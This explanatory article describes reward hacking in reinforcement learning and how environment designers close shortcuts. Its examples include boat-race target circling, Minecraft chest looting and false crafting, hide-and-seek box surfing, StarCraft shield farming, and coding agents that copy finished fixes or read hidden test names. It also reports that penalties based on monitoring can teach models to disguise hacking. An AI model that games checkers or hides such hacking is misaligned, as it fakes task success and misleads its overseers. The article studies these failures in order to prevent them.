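# Removing shortcuts from AI training environments so that agents learn the intended skill

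## How an easy route to the reward displaces a skill, and how designers close it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go and StarCraft II, to control robots and, more recently, to improve language models at mathematics and programming. Because nobody tells the agent how to earn the reward, it can find solutions that its designers never thought of. But if an easy trick earns the reward, the agent will often learn the trick and never acquire the harder skill. Designers commonly respond by changing the training environment so that the trick stops working.

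### The parts of a training environment

A training environment is the world, task and scoring in which an agent acts and from which it learns. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a very small one built for teaching, a five-by-five grid in which the agent starts in one corner and should reach the opposite one. The agent's observation is what it perceives, in this case the square it stands on. It has four actions, one for each direction. Rules of change determine what each action does. A move into an open square takes the agent there, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The reward is +10 at the goal, −10 in either of two pits, and −0.1 for each step, which penalizes longer routes. The episode ends at the goal or in a pit, and the agent starts again. A rollout is one complete attempt, and a policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing an action from what it observes.

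An environment for a coding agent has the same parts. The observations are the text of files and the output of commands, and the actions are commands and edits. The reward usually comes from a checker, which is a program, such as a set of tests, that determines whether the attempt counts as a success.

The intended skill is the ability that designers want an agent to acquire, and they choose a reward that they expect only that skill to earn. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without the skill. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to copying another student's homework to get the right answers without learning the material. They also describe a robotics task in which an arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking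 it. Earning reward in a way that satisfies the scoring but not the designers' purpose is called reward hacking. Training reinforces such behaviour just as it would a real solution, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out in the case of coding agents that recover a finished fix from the repository they work in.

An agent can learn a shortcut even when the intended route is worth more. Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5 and trained the agent ten times. Rewards in this grid lose 5 percent of their value with every step of delay, so at the start the eight-step walk to the goal is worth 6.38 and the four-step walk to a pit only about 4.0. The best policy is still to go to the goal, but all ten agents ended in a pit, because the pit is closer and falling into it ends the rollout before the agent has had much chance to discover the goal. Jueng then raised the pit's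 reward to +20, and again all ten agents went to a pit. This time they were following the best policy, because the pit is worth more than the goal once its reward exceeds about 7.8. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the first is caused by too little exploration and the second by a wrong reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a mathematical account of a similar effect, in which training can drift toward mediocre outputs at the expense of better-rewarded ones when the mediocre ones are more likely at the start.

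### A faulty reward or an unstated constraint

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, sorts reward hacking into two overlapping kinds by where the fault lies. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it through behaviour that the scoring rules allow but nobody wanted. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the designers left some constraint unstated, often because a human player would respect it without being told, and the agent gets around the task through a glitch or an omission. Designers usually fix the first kind by changing what earns reward and the second by changing the environment.

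OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made well known the standard example of a faulty reward, which comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

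At the time, OpenAI suggested imitating human players, collecting human feedback on the agent's attempts, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. None of these remedies changes the race course, which was part of the problem. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or if there had been no lagoon. Targets that stayed down once hit would also have ended the loop. The circling came from the combination of this score and this course, and a designer could have fixed either. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly count the choice of training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification.

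So the boundary between environmental faults and reward faults is blurred, and the classification sometimes depends on how designers fixed the problem. Dharna and colleagues classify one StarCraft II exploit as an environmental fault because the designers closed it by changing the simulator. They write that the same behaviour would count as a reward fault if the designers had penalised the agent instead.

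Penalizing a trick works only if something detects it each time the agent uses it, whereas making the trick impossible requires no detector. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) add in *SimHack* that penalties based on monitoring can teach a model to disguise its hacking. They are not especially hopeful about making tricks impossible either, because finding every loophole in advance gets harder as environments grow more complex.

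### Forty-five successes against one

A shortcut can dominate training even when the agent tries it no more often than the intended route. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 rollouts. It tries the shortcut in 50 of them and succeeds 45 times, because the shortcut works 90 percent of the time. It tries the intended route in another 50 and succeeds once, because it is still bad at that route and succeeds only 2 percent of the time. The other 900 rollouts earn nothing. The shortcut produced 45 of the 46 successes, so it makes up about 98 percent of what training reinforces. In the next 1,000 rollouts the agent will try the shortcut more often, and the shortcut's share of successes will rise further.

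For many training methods the position is worse than this count suggests, since they compare each result with the average. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by an AI alignment research group, works with a simple policy in which the push that training gives to an option is proportional to

(how often the agent tries it) × (its reward − the average reward).

With a reward of 1 for each success, the average over all 1,000 rollouts is 0.046. The intended route earns an average of only 0.02 per try, so training makes it rarer. The table shows the push on each option with the shortcut open and after a designer has closed it. The second case assumes that the agent still tries the shortcut in 5 percent of rollouts but now always fails.

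| What the agent tries | Rollouts | Successes, shortcut open | Push, shortcut open | Successes, shortcut closed | Push, shortcut closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 50 | 45 | +0.0427 | 0 | −0.00005 |
| Intended route | 50 | 1 | −0.0013 | 1 | +0.00095 |
| Anything else | 900 | 0 | −0.0414 | 0 | −0.0009 |

After the shortcut is closed, training reinforces the intended route instead of discouraging it, even though the agent has become no better at it. This reinforcement is only about one forty-fifth as strong as what the shortcut used to receive.

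Geodesic warns that its toy models are not proof of what happens in language models. In one case, an honest route works 80 percent of the time and a hack always works. If the two start out equally likely, the policy learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns the honest route first, then switches to the hack if training continues long enough.

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs of actual language models on programming problems, using two model sizes and two known loopholes. For each run, they noted the step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. The same starting model could also reach it at very different times, depending on the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task and the learning rate. The 45-to-1 ratio therefore shows the direction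 in which training first pushes the model, but it is a poor guide to when the shortcut will take over.

### When too little is left to learn from

With the shortcut closed, the agent in the example has one success per 1,000 rollouts to learn from, which may be too few. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models, scores each rollout against the average for a group of rollouts on the same task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if every rollout in the group fails, all of them score zero, none differs from the average, and the task contributes nothing to the update. At one success in 1,000, a group of eight has roughly a 0.8 percent chance (8 × 0.001) of containing a success, compared with about 31 percent while the shortcut was open. *POPE* (2026) describes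 the resulting spiral, in which a model gets better at easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a run in which the reward started at exactly 0.000 and stayed there for 156 steps, because the task was far beyond the model and every attempt failed. On the dashboard, this looked the same as a slow start. The fix was to start with an easier task and gradually increase the difficulty, rather than a cleverer algorithm. Verma now checks before any run that some early attempts succeed while others fail.

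The other usual remedy is to reward intermediate steps. In *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, 16 percent of groups of attempts provided any learning signal when the reward came only at the end. Adding a reward at each turn for correct tool use raised this to 99.6 percent, because two failed attempts could now receive different scores.

But an agent can exploit an intermediate reward too. Krakovna and colleagues interpret CoastRunners this way, with targets that were meant to reward progress along the course but made circling the best policy. They note an exception for "potential-based" rewards. This kind of reward depends on the change in some measure of progress, so a loop back to the starting point earns nothing overall, ignoring any discount for delay. If the boat had gained points for moving forward along the course and lost them for moving back, it would have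 gained nothing by circling in the lagoon.

Partial credit does not seem to protect much against reward hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared a reward for each test passed with an all-or-nothing reward in a coding environment. Hacking began slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant, and by the end of training, models hacked to nearly the same extent under both rewards.

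Starting with easier tasks has a better record on learning, but it can also bring on hacking sooner. Cai and colleagues measured how many attempts a model needed to solve each problem, up to 256, and chose a suitable range of difficulty accordingly. They also supplied a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems near the limit of the model's ability. After three rounds, the models could solve 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than before training, while the figure stayed about the same with ordinary reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues, however, found that putting the easy tasks first led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. Their tentative explanation is that this leaves the hard tasks for late in training, when honest successes are too rare to compete with a hack. Allowing more attempts per task, another natural response to sparse rewards, can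 have the same effect because the model is more likely to find a rare hack. Designers who close one route and then ease the task therefore have good reason to look for routes that are still open.

### The means of closing a route

Hardening is the general name for changing an environment or its checker so that known shortcuts no longer work. Several of the examples below come from Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, who trained a language model in 147 environments and made 305 repairs along the way. A designer can:

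- remove the object that makes the easy reward possible, such as a loot chest in Minecraft that supplies ready-made goods;
- remove the action, as Zarov and colleagues did when they barred software that agents had to write from scratch in the language Rust from launching other programs, after one "Rust" server turned out to run a Python one;
- hide information that gives the answer away, whether a finished fix in a software repository or the names of hidden tests in an error message;
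- add randomness or variety so that memory stops paying, as when Zarov and colleagues altered the historical storms in an insurance simulator to keep the agent from recognising the season;
- correct a rule of the simulated world, for instance by making targets in a boat race stay down once hit;
- protect the checker, for example by bringing the hidden tests into the agent's workspace only when it submits its work, and deleting them afterwards.

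*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested such measures together on already trained models equipped with tools. Hardening the environment cut the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success stayed about the same (83.2 percent before, 82.8 after). Protecting the checker helped most, followed by restricting access to files. No model was learning during these tests, so they don't show whether an agent that trains in a hardened environment acquires the intended skill.

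Zarov and colleagues found that when they closed one shortcut during training, the agents often switched to another. They advise designers to enforce the property they care about, such as "written from scratch", rather than block each trick as it appears. Their barriers also stopped some legitimate work, so they had to change several from blocks to warnings.

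## Minecraft: chests, trading and the crafting menu

Minecraft is a video game in which a player explores a world of blocks, digs up materials and turns them into tools. The game generates a new landscape for each world. It sets no particular goal, so researchers have chosen their own, the best known of which is to obtain a diamond after starting with nothing. This takes many steps, but a player can skip some of them by finding or buying ready-made items in villages.

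### The chain of tools

Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine them. The player first chops a tree for logs, then makes the logs into planks and the planks into sticks and a crafting table. The player must place the table on the ground before using it to make larger items, starting with a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe breaks stone into cobblestone, which the player uses to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe mines iron ore, the furnace smelts the ore into ingots, and the player combines ingots and sticks to make the iron pickaxe. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023).

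An agent that acts at random will almost never chop a log, which is the first step towards the diamond. With the game's ordinary controls, chopping a log means holding down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, put the chance of doing this at random at one half to the power of 60, or about one in a billion billion. Designers therefore reward the items an agent collects on the way to the diamond as well as the diamond itself.

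### Villages and the price of a looted diamond

Minecraft generates villages along with the landscape. Their chests hold finished items, and in the ordinary game a smith's chest can contain iron ingots, an iron pickaxe or diamonds. Villagers pay emeralds for goods such as coal, and some sell iron pickaxes. An agent that gets its pickaxe from a chest or a villager doesn't need a furnace, ore or stone tools. If it finds a diamond in a chest, it doesn't need a pickaxe either. Whether this counts as cheating depends on which skill the designers wanted the agent to learn.

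How much an agent gains by taking items from a chest depends on the reward. The ObtainDiamond task in MineRL, a software package for training agents in Minecraft, rewards an agent the first time it obtains each of 12 items. The rewards rise from 1 for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. The first eleven add up to 547, so an agent that took a diamond from a chest and did nothing else would earn almost twice as much as one that gathered and crafted everything up to the iron pickaxe.

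Hafner and colleagues built their own Diamond environment on top of MineRL, with the same 12 items but a reward of 1 for each. A looted diamond alone earns one twelfth of the total, so the agent still has good reason to make the other items. They chose equal rewards to make the total easy to interpret, since it roughly equals the number of milestones reached, and didn't present the change as a defence against looting.

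### An environment without a "use" button

Hafner and colleagues used the Diamond environment to train DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict how the game will continue and practises on the predictions. Ecosyste.ms' *Diamond Env* (2023), which includes a copy of the environment's documentation, lists all 25 actions. One does nothing, and ten move the agent, turn its view, or make it jump or attack. The other 14 place, craft, equip or smelt a particular item. The agent crafts with a single action, such as "craft stone pickaxe", instead of operating a menu. The action works if the agent has the materials and, where necessary, a table nearby.

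The list of actions has no equivalent of the ordinary game's "use" button, which opens chests and starts trades with villagers, and neither does ObtainDiamond. Agents in these environments therefore cannot open chests or trade. This restriction was probably a by-product, because the documentation explains the short list as a way to make algorithms easier to compare.

Removing a general-purpose button also removes its harmless uses. In the ordinary game, the button lets a player eat, open doors and sleep in a bed. In the Diamond environment, the agent can see how hungry it is but has no way to eat.

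The agent can't trade, but it can probably still get items from village chests. MineRL describes ObtainDiamond as starting on a random survival map that matches the normal conditions for human players, and normal maps contain villages. Hafner and colleagues describe changes to the controls, the speed of breaking blocks and the end of a rollout, but none that removes villages. In the ordinary game, breaking a chest spills its contents on the ground, where the player can pick them up by walking over them. The agent has an attack action that breaks blocks. Hafner and colleagues also adopted an earlier setting that makes breaking blocks easier, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random rarely holds a key down for long.

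So an agent that found a village could presumably smash a smith's chest and collect the reward for whatever fell out. The success rates can't show whether this happened, since the environment rewards a diamond in the inventory wherever it came from. A designer could prevent this by turning off villages. The ordinary game has an option for this, but it also removes other structures such as abandoned mines. Alternatively, the environment could keep the villages and reward a diamond only if the agent had just mined diamond ore, which is the skill the designer wants it to learn.

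All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps of training, without human examples. Hafner and colleagues also trained agents with three other algorithms. Several of those algorithms got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. Even by the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4 percent of rollouts, each of which lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play.

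### Faults that cost honest agents their reward

A fault in an environment can also block the intended route. Hafner and colleagues had people play the original MineRL environment and found that it ended a rollout as soon as the player broke diamond ore. Sometimes the diamond went straight into the inventory, but when it fell to the ground, the rollout ended before the player could collect it. An agent that had done everything right then received no reward for the diamond. Hafner and colleagues removed this rule, so that a rollout ends only when the agent dies or runs out of time.

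They also found that the agent had to hold the jump key for more than one step to jump, so their version keeps the key pressed in the background for 200 milliseconds. Both repairs made the intended skill more likely to earn reward. When successes are scarce, this helps in the same way as closing a shortcut, though neither repair closed one.

Competitors in a MineRL contest reported the opposite fault. The ObtainDiamond task should reward each item only once per rollout, but on their machines it also rewarded further copies. One competitor suspected that the organisers had swapped the task with its "dense" variant, which rewards every copy by design.

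In the ordinary game, one log makes four planks, and four planks make eight sticks. MineRL gives 1 point for a log, 2 for a plank and 4 for a stick. If every copy counted, turning a single log into sticks would earn 1 + 8 + 32 = 41 points. Twenty-five logs would earn 1,025 points, slightly more than a diamond, and an agent could collect them without going underground. Rewarding each type of item only once removes this incentive. The Diamond environment also follows this rule, although an agent there must still gather several of some items to make the next one.

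Its only repeatable reward is a small one for health. The agent loses 0.01 for each point of health it loses and gains 0.01 for each point it recovers, so it gains nothing by repeatedly getting hurt and healing.

### OpenAI's agent and the full controls

By contrast, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI kept the mouse and keyboard that human players use. They wanted an agent to learn from the many Minecraft videos online, which show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. They paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, and used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a program that infers actions from video. The program labelled about 70,000 hours of online play, which a second model, the base model, learned to imitate.

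The base model visited villages and took rare items from their chests, as people do in such videos. Baker and colleagues then trained a version of it further on recordings of contractors building houses, and that version raided villages more often. Both models learned to loot by imitation, without being rewarded for it. An agent that begins reinforcement learning from such a model therefore already has a habit that a designer might hope it would never discover.

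Baker and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They rewarded it for each item along the way, up to roughly the number a human player would need. The first 20 planks earned 1 point in total, the first crafting table earned 1 point, and any more of either earned nothing. Without this limit, the agent might have earned more by piling up planks than by making the table.

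The reward sometimes favoured the wrong choice. Once the agent has made a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn the points for cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a table to make a stone pickaxe next, so it does better to take a few seconds to pick the table up first. Baker and colleagues call such a reward deceptive, because the fastest way to get one item makes the next one harder to get.

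### Items that appeared without being crafted

The full controls also included a crafting menu, which had a fault. *GROOT* (2023), a paper on a Minecraft agent that learns from gameplay videos, describes normal crafting as four steps: opening the inventory, clicking on the recipe book, clicking on the item and dragging it into the inventory. Between the last two steps, the game places the ingredients on a small crafting grid, and it uses them up when the player takes the finished item.

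Dharna and colleagues recount how OpenAI's agent found a way to skip the end of this procedure. It clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory before the grid had filled, and the item still appeared in the inventory. The agent had used no materials, the game did not count the item as crafted, and the item was unusable. But the reward program checked only whether the agent had obtained the item, so the agent received the reward.

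Consider what this does to the crafting table:

1. The agent makes a false table and collects the reward of 1.
2. It cannot place the false table on the ground, so it never gets the larger crafting grid.
3. Without that grid it cannot make a wooden pickaxe, and without the pickaxe it cannot mine cobblestone.
4. It therefore has no way to make a working stone pickaxe or furnace, and cannot mine iron ore.

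The limits on the reward probably made the problem worse. Baker and colleagues rewarded only one crafting table per rollout. If the false table had already earned that reward, a real table was valuable only for the tools that the agent could later make with it. A proficient human makes the first wooden tool about 400 actions after the first table. An agent that rarely gets that far has little chance to learn that the real table is better.

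Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that false crafting stops being worthwhile once an agent often reaches the later, more valuable items, because it gives a small immediate reward but spoils the rest of the rollout. An agent that already knows the real method may rediscover the trick and then abandon it. This resembles the grid with a small reward in the pit, where a better policy existed but the agents didn't try it often enough to learn that it was better.

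The same explanation has been proposed for why one version of the agent avoided the trick. Before reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues trained this "early-game" model further to imitate videos of the first minutes of play, in which people constantly make tables and simple tools. It made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the base model and 6.1 times as many planks. Real crafting was therefore more common when the rewards began, and was more likely to lead to a pickaxe before the false method took over.

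The early-game model went on to make an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of rollouts, find diamonds in almost 20 percent and make a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Human players with the same goal and time limit managed 57, 15 and 12 percent. Baker and colleagues achieved this by changing the agent's starting knowledge while keeping the full controls. The Diamond environment has no recipe book, so the problem can't arise there, but an agent trained in it doesn't learn to use one either.

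The two accounts differ on how much damage false crafting did. Dharna and colleagues write that reinforcement learning from the base model failed to achieve even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, and that the researchers mainly blamed the false items. Baker and colleagues report that the same kind of training reached iron ore and furnaces but failed at smelting. They suggest that the base model was too unlikely to smelt an ingot, even with the right materials.

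The agent in the published run obtained iron ore, which is hard to reconcile with the first account. No recipe produces iron ore, and mining it takes a working stone pickaxe, so the agent must have made real tools. Dharna and colleagues may be describing an earlier run, or false crafting may only have slowed the agent down. The published figures come from one training run per method, which makes it harder to tell which explanation is right.

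Other results from Baker and colleagues also suggest that false crafting was only part of the explanation. Their training included a penalty for straying too far from what the model had learned by imitation. When they removed it, even the early-game model never got beyond crafting tables, probably because it lost the ability to make a pickaxe while practising the earlier steps. The model that had imitated house-building made 213 times as many crafting tables as the base model. In preliminary tests it learned faster at first, but the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 rollouts, so being good at real crafting was evidently not enough. A run from the base model with the menu repaired would show how much of the difference came from false crafting.

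### Shortcuts for the human competitors

The MineRL contests had a similar problem with their human competitors. The organisers wanted them to develop learning methods that would work outside Minecraft, but a competitor who knew the game could hard-code the order in which to make tools and win without improving any learning method.

*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers tried to prevent this in the main "research" track. Their rules prohibited hand-written behaviour, extra rewards and the manual removal of useless actions. They also disguised the agent's observations and actions as codes, so a competitor could not write "if there are enough planks, make a table", because nobody could tell which code stood for planks or which one made a table. In the final round, the organisers trained each entry themselves on new worlds, for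 at most eight million steps, and read the code for violations. They later disqualified the original winner of the 2020 contest, which had scored over 70, for breaking the rules.

In 2021 the organisers added an "intro" track that allowed almost anything except modifying the environment. Its winner scored 645.55, averaged over 100 rollouts, against 76.97 for the winner of the research track. The research winner scored less than the 99 an agent would get by making every item up to the stone pickaxe and furnace every time, and nothing more.

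Two teams, WinOrGoHome and X3, placed near the top of both tracks. WinOrGoHome scored 645.55 with few restrictions and 22.97 with many, while X3 scored 442.38 and 76.97. X3's intro entry followed hand-written rules for everything except chopping trees, which it had learned, and it found a diamond in 10 percent of rollouts. WinOrGoHome used reinforcement learning throughout, but the team designed the 20 actions its agent could choose from and blocked some of them when they made no sense. The agent found 21 diamonds in 100 rollouts.

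Kanervisto and colleagues explain why this kind of help is so effective. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent has to place a table, look at it and choose the right action. It needs to do this only once per rollout, so it gets very little practice, whereas a programmer can script the steps in a line or two. Chopping trees involves finding a tree and walking up to it, which is hard to write down as rules and easier to learn.

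The tracks also had different training limits, so the gap between them reflects more than the value of hand-written knowledge. WinOrGoHome's intro entry trained on about 2.5 billion frames of play, roughly 300 times the research limit.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Each of these groups reports how often its agent obtains a diamond, but the worlds, controls and time limits differ.

| Agent | Controls | Time limit | Rollouts with a diamond |
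|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome, intro track, 2021 | 20 designed actions | 15 minutes | 21% |
| Early-game model of Baker and colleagues | Mouse and keyboard | 10 minutes | almost 20% |
| DreamerV3 | 25 actions, no menu | 30 minutes | 0.4% |

The differences in this table mostly reflect how much help each agent had. DreamerV3 looks by far the worst, but it started from scratch, without human examples or special actions for mining.

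Many agents based on language models know the recipes before they start, from their training data or from a list that the researchers supply. Some also get recipes from the environment. *ADAM* (2024) gives an example from Voyager, an agent that plays by writing code. When the original version of Voyager tried to make an iron chestplate without enough material, it returned an error message stating that it needed seven more iron ingots. An agent that reads such messages can work out the recipe without experimenting, so they leak information in a test of whether it can discover recipes.

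*VistaWise* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports an agent that obtained a diamond in 33 percent of attempts, compared with 25 percent for the best earlier agent in the paper's comparison. The agent uses the language model GPT-4o and plays the ordinary game on a desktop computer. It controls the mouse and keyboard through a library of ready-made routines, including crafting, and can look up which items it needs in a collection of facts that the researchers compiled from online text. The routines and stored facts make its setup more like the intro track than the research track.

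The 33 percent figure comes from 15 attempts, five of which produced a diamond. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent, and the lead over 25 percent may be luck. Fu and colleagues also took the other agents' scores from earlier papers instead of running those agents under the same conditions. At least one entry seems to be a mistake. They credit OpenAI's agent with an iron pickaxe in 57 percent of attempts and a diamond in 15 percent, but Baker and colleagues give those figures for human players and report higher ones for the agent.

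The version of the game also matters, because Minecraft only gained the recipe book in version 1.12. Fu and colleagues used version 1.11.2, as did Hafner and colleagues, so the trick that OpenAI's agent found was not available to their agents, whatever controls they had.

*BAR* (2025) presents an agent that plans backwards from the goal, and one of its two main tests takes place outside the game. The agent writes a plan for each of 53 tasks, and the score depends on how closely the steps match a plan that three experienced players agreed on. A plan to loot a village chest would score badly even if it worked. This closes the shortcut, but only because the test marks down any solution that the experts didn't write down. A high planning score is also weak evidence that an agent could find the ore or survive the trip.

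Dreamer 4 (2025), the successor to DreamerV3, learned to obtain diamonds with mouse and keyboard without acting in the real game during training. It learned a simulation of the game using only recordings of play, then practised inside it. With this method, a designer also has to guard against faults in the simulation itself. Dharna and colleagues describe an older case from the shooting game Doom, in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of the game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing or put out their fireballs as they formed, but neither worked in the real game.

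## Hide-and-seek, StarCraft II and NetHack: correcting the simulator after agents exploit it

The Doom agent exploited errors in a simulator that a neural network had learned. Hand-written simulators contain errors too, and designers often notice one only after an agent has used it. They can then correct the error or leave it in to study the resulting behaviour. OpenAI's researchers did both in a hide-and-seek experiment.

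### Running away for ever

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested whether competition alone could lead agents to use objects as tools. They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for touching objects.

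A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, and neither team earns points during that time, so a hider can earn at most 144 points. Agents move by applying a force to themselves. They can also grab a nearby object, which ties it to them until they let go, or lock it in place so that only their own team can unlock it.

In early versions, the floor had no edge. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and then ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. This earned full reward, because the reward depends only on who can see whom. If both teams run at the same speed, the seekers can never make up the 96-step head start, so the hiders always won and had no reason to build anything.

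The researchers enclosed the space with walls and deducted 10 points from agents that went too far outside a square 18 metres across, enough to cancel ten steps of perfect hiding. Dharna and colleagues suppose that the penalty was a backup in case the agents got past the walls.

How often the hiders ran away is less clear. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduces OpenAI's description of hiders learning "in rare cases" to run off with a box if there is no penalty for leaving. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the arena.

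### Forts, ramps and surfing on boxes

Once running away no longer worked, the agents began to use the objects as the researchers had hoped. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together or against walls and lock them to form a shelter. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to move a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders countered by moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there while the seekers still couldn't move.

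After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena to the shelter. Baker and colleagues, who had expected no further developments, called this box surfing.

The exploit works because the simulator moves an agent by applying an outside force to it, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. A person standing on a box can't glide along by pushing forwards, because their feet push the box backwards just as hard. The simulated force produces no such backward push, so an agent that is grabbing the box beneath it takes the box along.

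The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before building their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this at 458 million games. The defence was incomplete because an arena can hold up to nine boxes, and one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned this defence.

The hiders also stopped the seekers by exploiting how the simulator handles contact between objects. By pushing a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, they could force it through the wall and out of the game. The simulation runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine that lets colliding objects overlap slightly and then pushes them apart, so a ramp that went far enough into the wall would presumably come out on the other side. According to Quanta Magazine, the boxes were too high to climb without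 a ramp, so removing the two ramps prevented surfing as well as jumping in.

The seekers also exploited contact physics. If they ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, they could launch themselves into the air, probably again because of how the engine separates overlapping objects.

### What the researchers corrected and what they kept

The published accounts describe a correction for only one of these exploits, running away. They mention the two ramp tricks as surprises but don't describe a fix. Box surfing became one of the experiment's main findings. It was the fifth of six stages in the contest between the teams, and the sixth was the defence against it. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that nobody had expected surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did."

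In principle, the researchers could easily have fixed the simulator by applying the movement force only while an agent was standing on the ground. The contest might then have ended two stages earlier, with the locked ramps, where they had expected it to end.

Whether surfing counts as a shortcut depends on the intended skill. The seekers combined a ramp and a box into a new tool, which is what the experiment was meant to encourage. But the tool relies on motion that is impossible for real objects, so the seekers learned nothing from it about moving real boxes. Baker and colleagues seem to have held both views. They present surfing as a stage of progress, but their closing discussion lists it among the unwanted behaviours that better methods of building environments should prevent.

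Closing the escape route led the agents to learn fort-building, as the researchers wanted, but the agents could hardly use the skill outside the game. The researchers gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and compared them with agents that had no previous training and agents that had trained by exploring for its own sake. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher on three of the tasks, though not by much. On a task that involved building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents with no previous training, despite having built shelters in hundreds of millions of games.

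### StarCraft II: shields that grow back

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of 14 small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II designed to test whether agents can learn to cooperate when each sees only its own surroundings. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in computer player, which follows hand-written rules, controls the enemy. Researchers compare learning methods by how often the agents win.

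Wins are often too rare to learn from, so SMAC's default reward also gives points for progress. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the rewards as one point for each point of damage, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. Damage to shields counts as well as damage to health. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that grow back if nobody attacks them for a while.

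The agents learned to use this. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents would hold off killing a Protoss unit, wait for its shields to recover, and then shoot the shields down again.

In one of the battles, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight at close range. In the ordinary game, a Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shields. Destroying all five once earns 750 reward points for damage and 50 for kills, and winning adds 200, for a total of 1,000. Each time a Zealot's shields grow back completely, the agents can earn another 50 points by damaging them again. Four such recoveries are worth as much as the bonus for winning, and the agents can repeat this with several Zealots in turn.

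In theory, a team could shoot down shields for most of the battle and still win just before time runs out. But SMAC counts a battle that reaches the time limit as a defeat, so a team that waits too long loses while earning a high reward.

In this battle, the exploit is also close to the intended skill. Zealots beat Stalkers in close combat, so Samvelyan and colleagues expected the Stalkers to win by "kiting", which means repeatedly retreating and shooting so that the enemy can't catch up. A team that kites well will leave some Zealots alone for long enough to recover. To use the exploit, it then only has to learn to prolong the battle.

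Dharna and colleagues classify this as a fault in the reward. They write that the researchers patched it, but don't explain how. The reward could be corrected by deducting a point for every point of shield that grows back. Each cycle of recovery and damage would then earn nothing overall, as circling would have for the boat in CoastRunners under a potential-based reward. Turning off shield recovery in the simulator would also end the exploit, but then the agents would no longer need to learn to finish off a weakened enemy quickly.

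SMAC's default reward may not include such a deduction. *UneVEn* (2020) describes the damage part of the reward as the change in enemy health and shields from one step to the next, and mentions a setting named "reward only positive". If that setting means that agents lose no reward when enemies recover, they can still gain reward from the loop, unless the patch prevented it in some other way.

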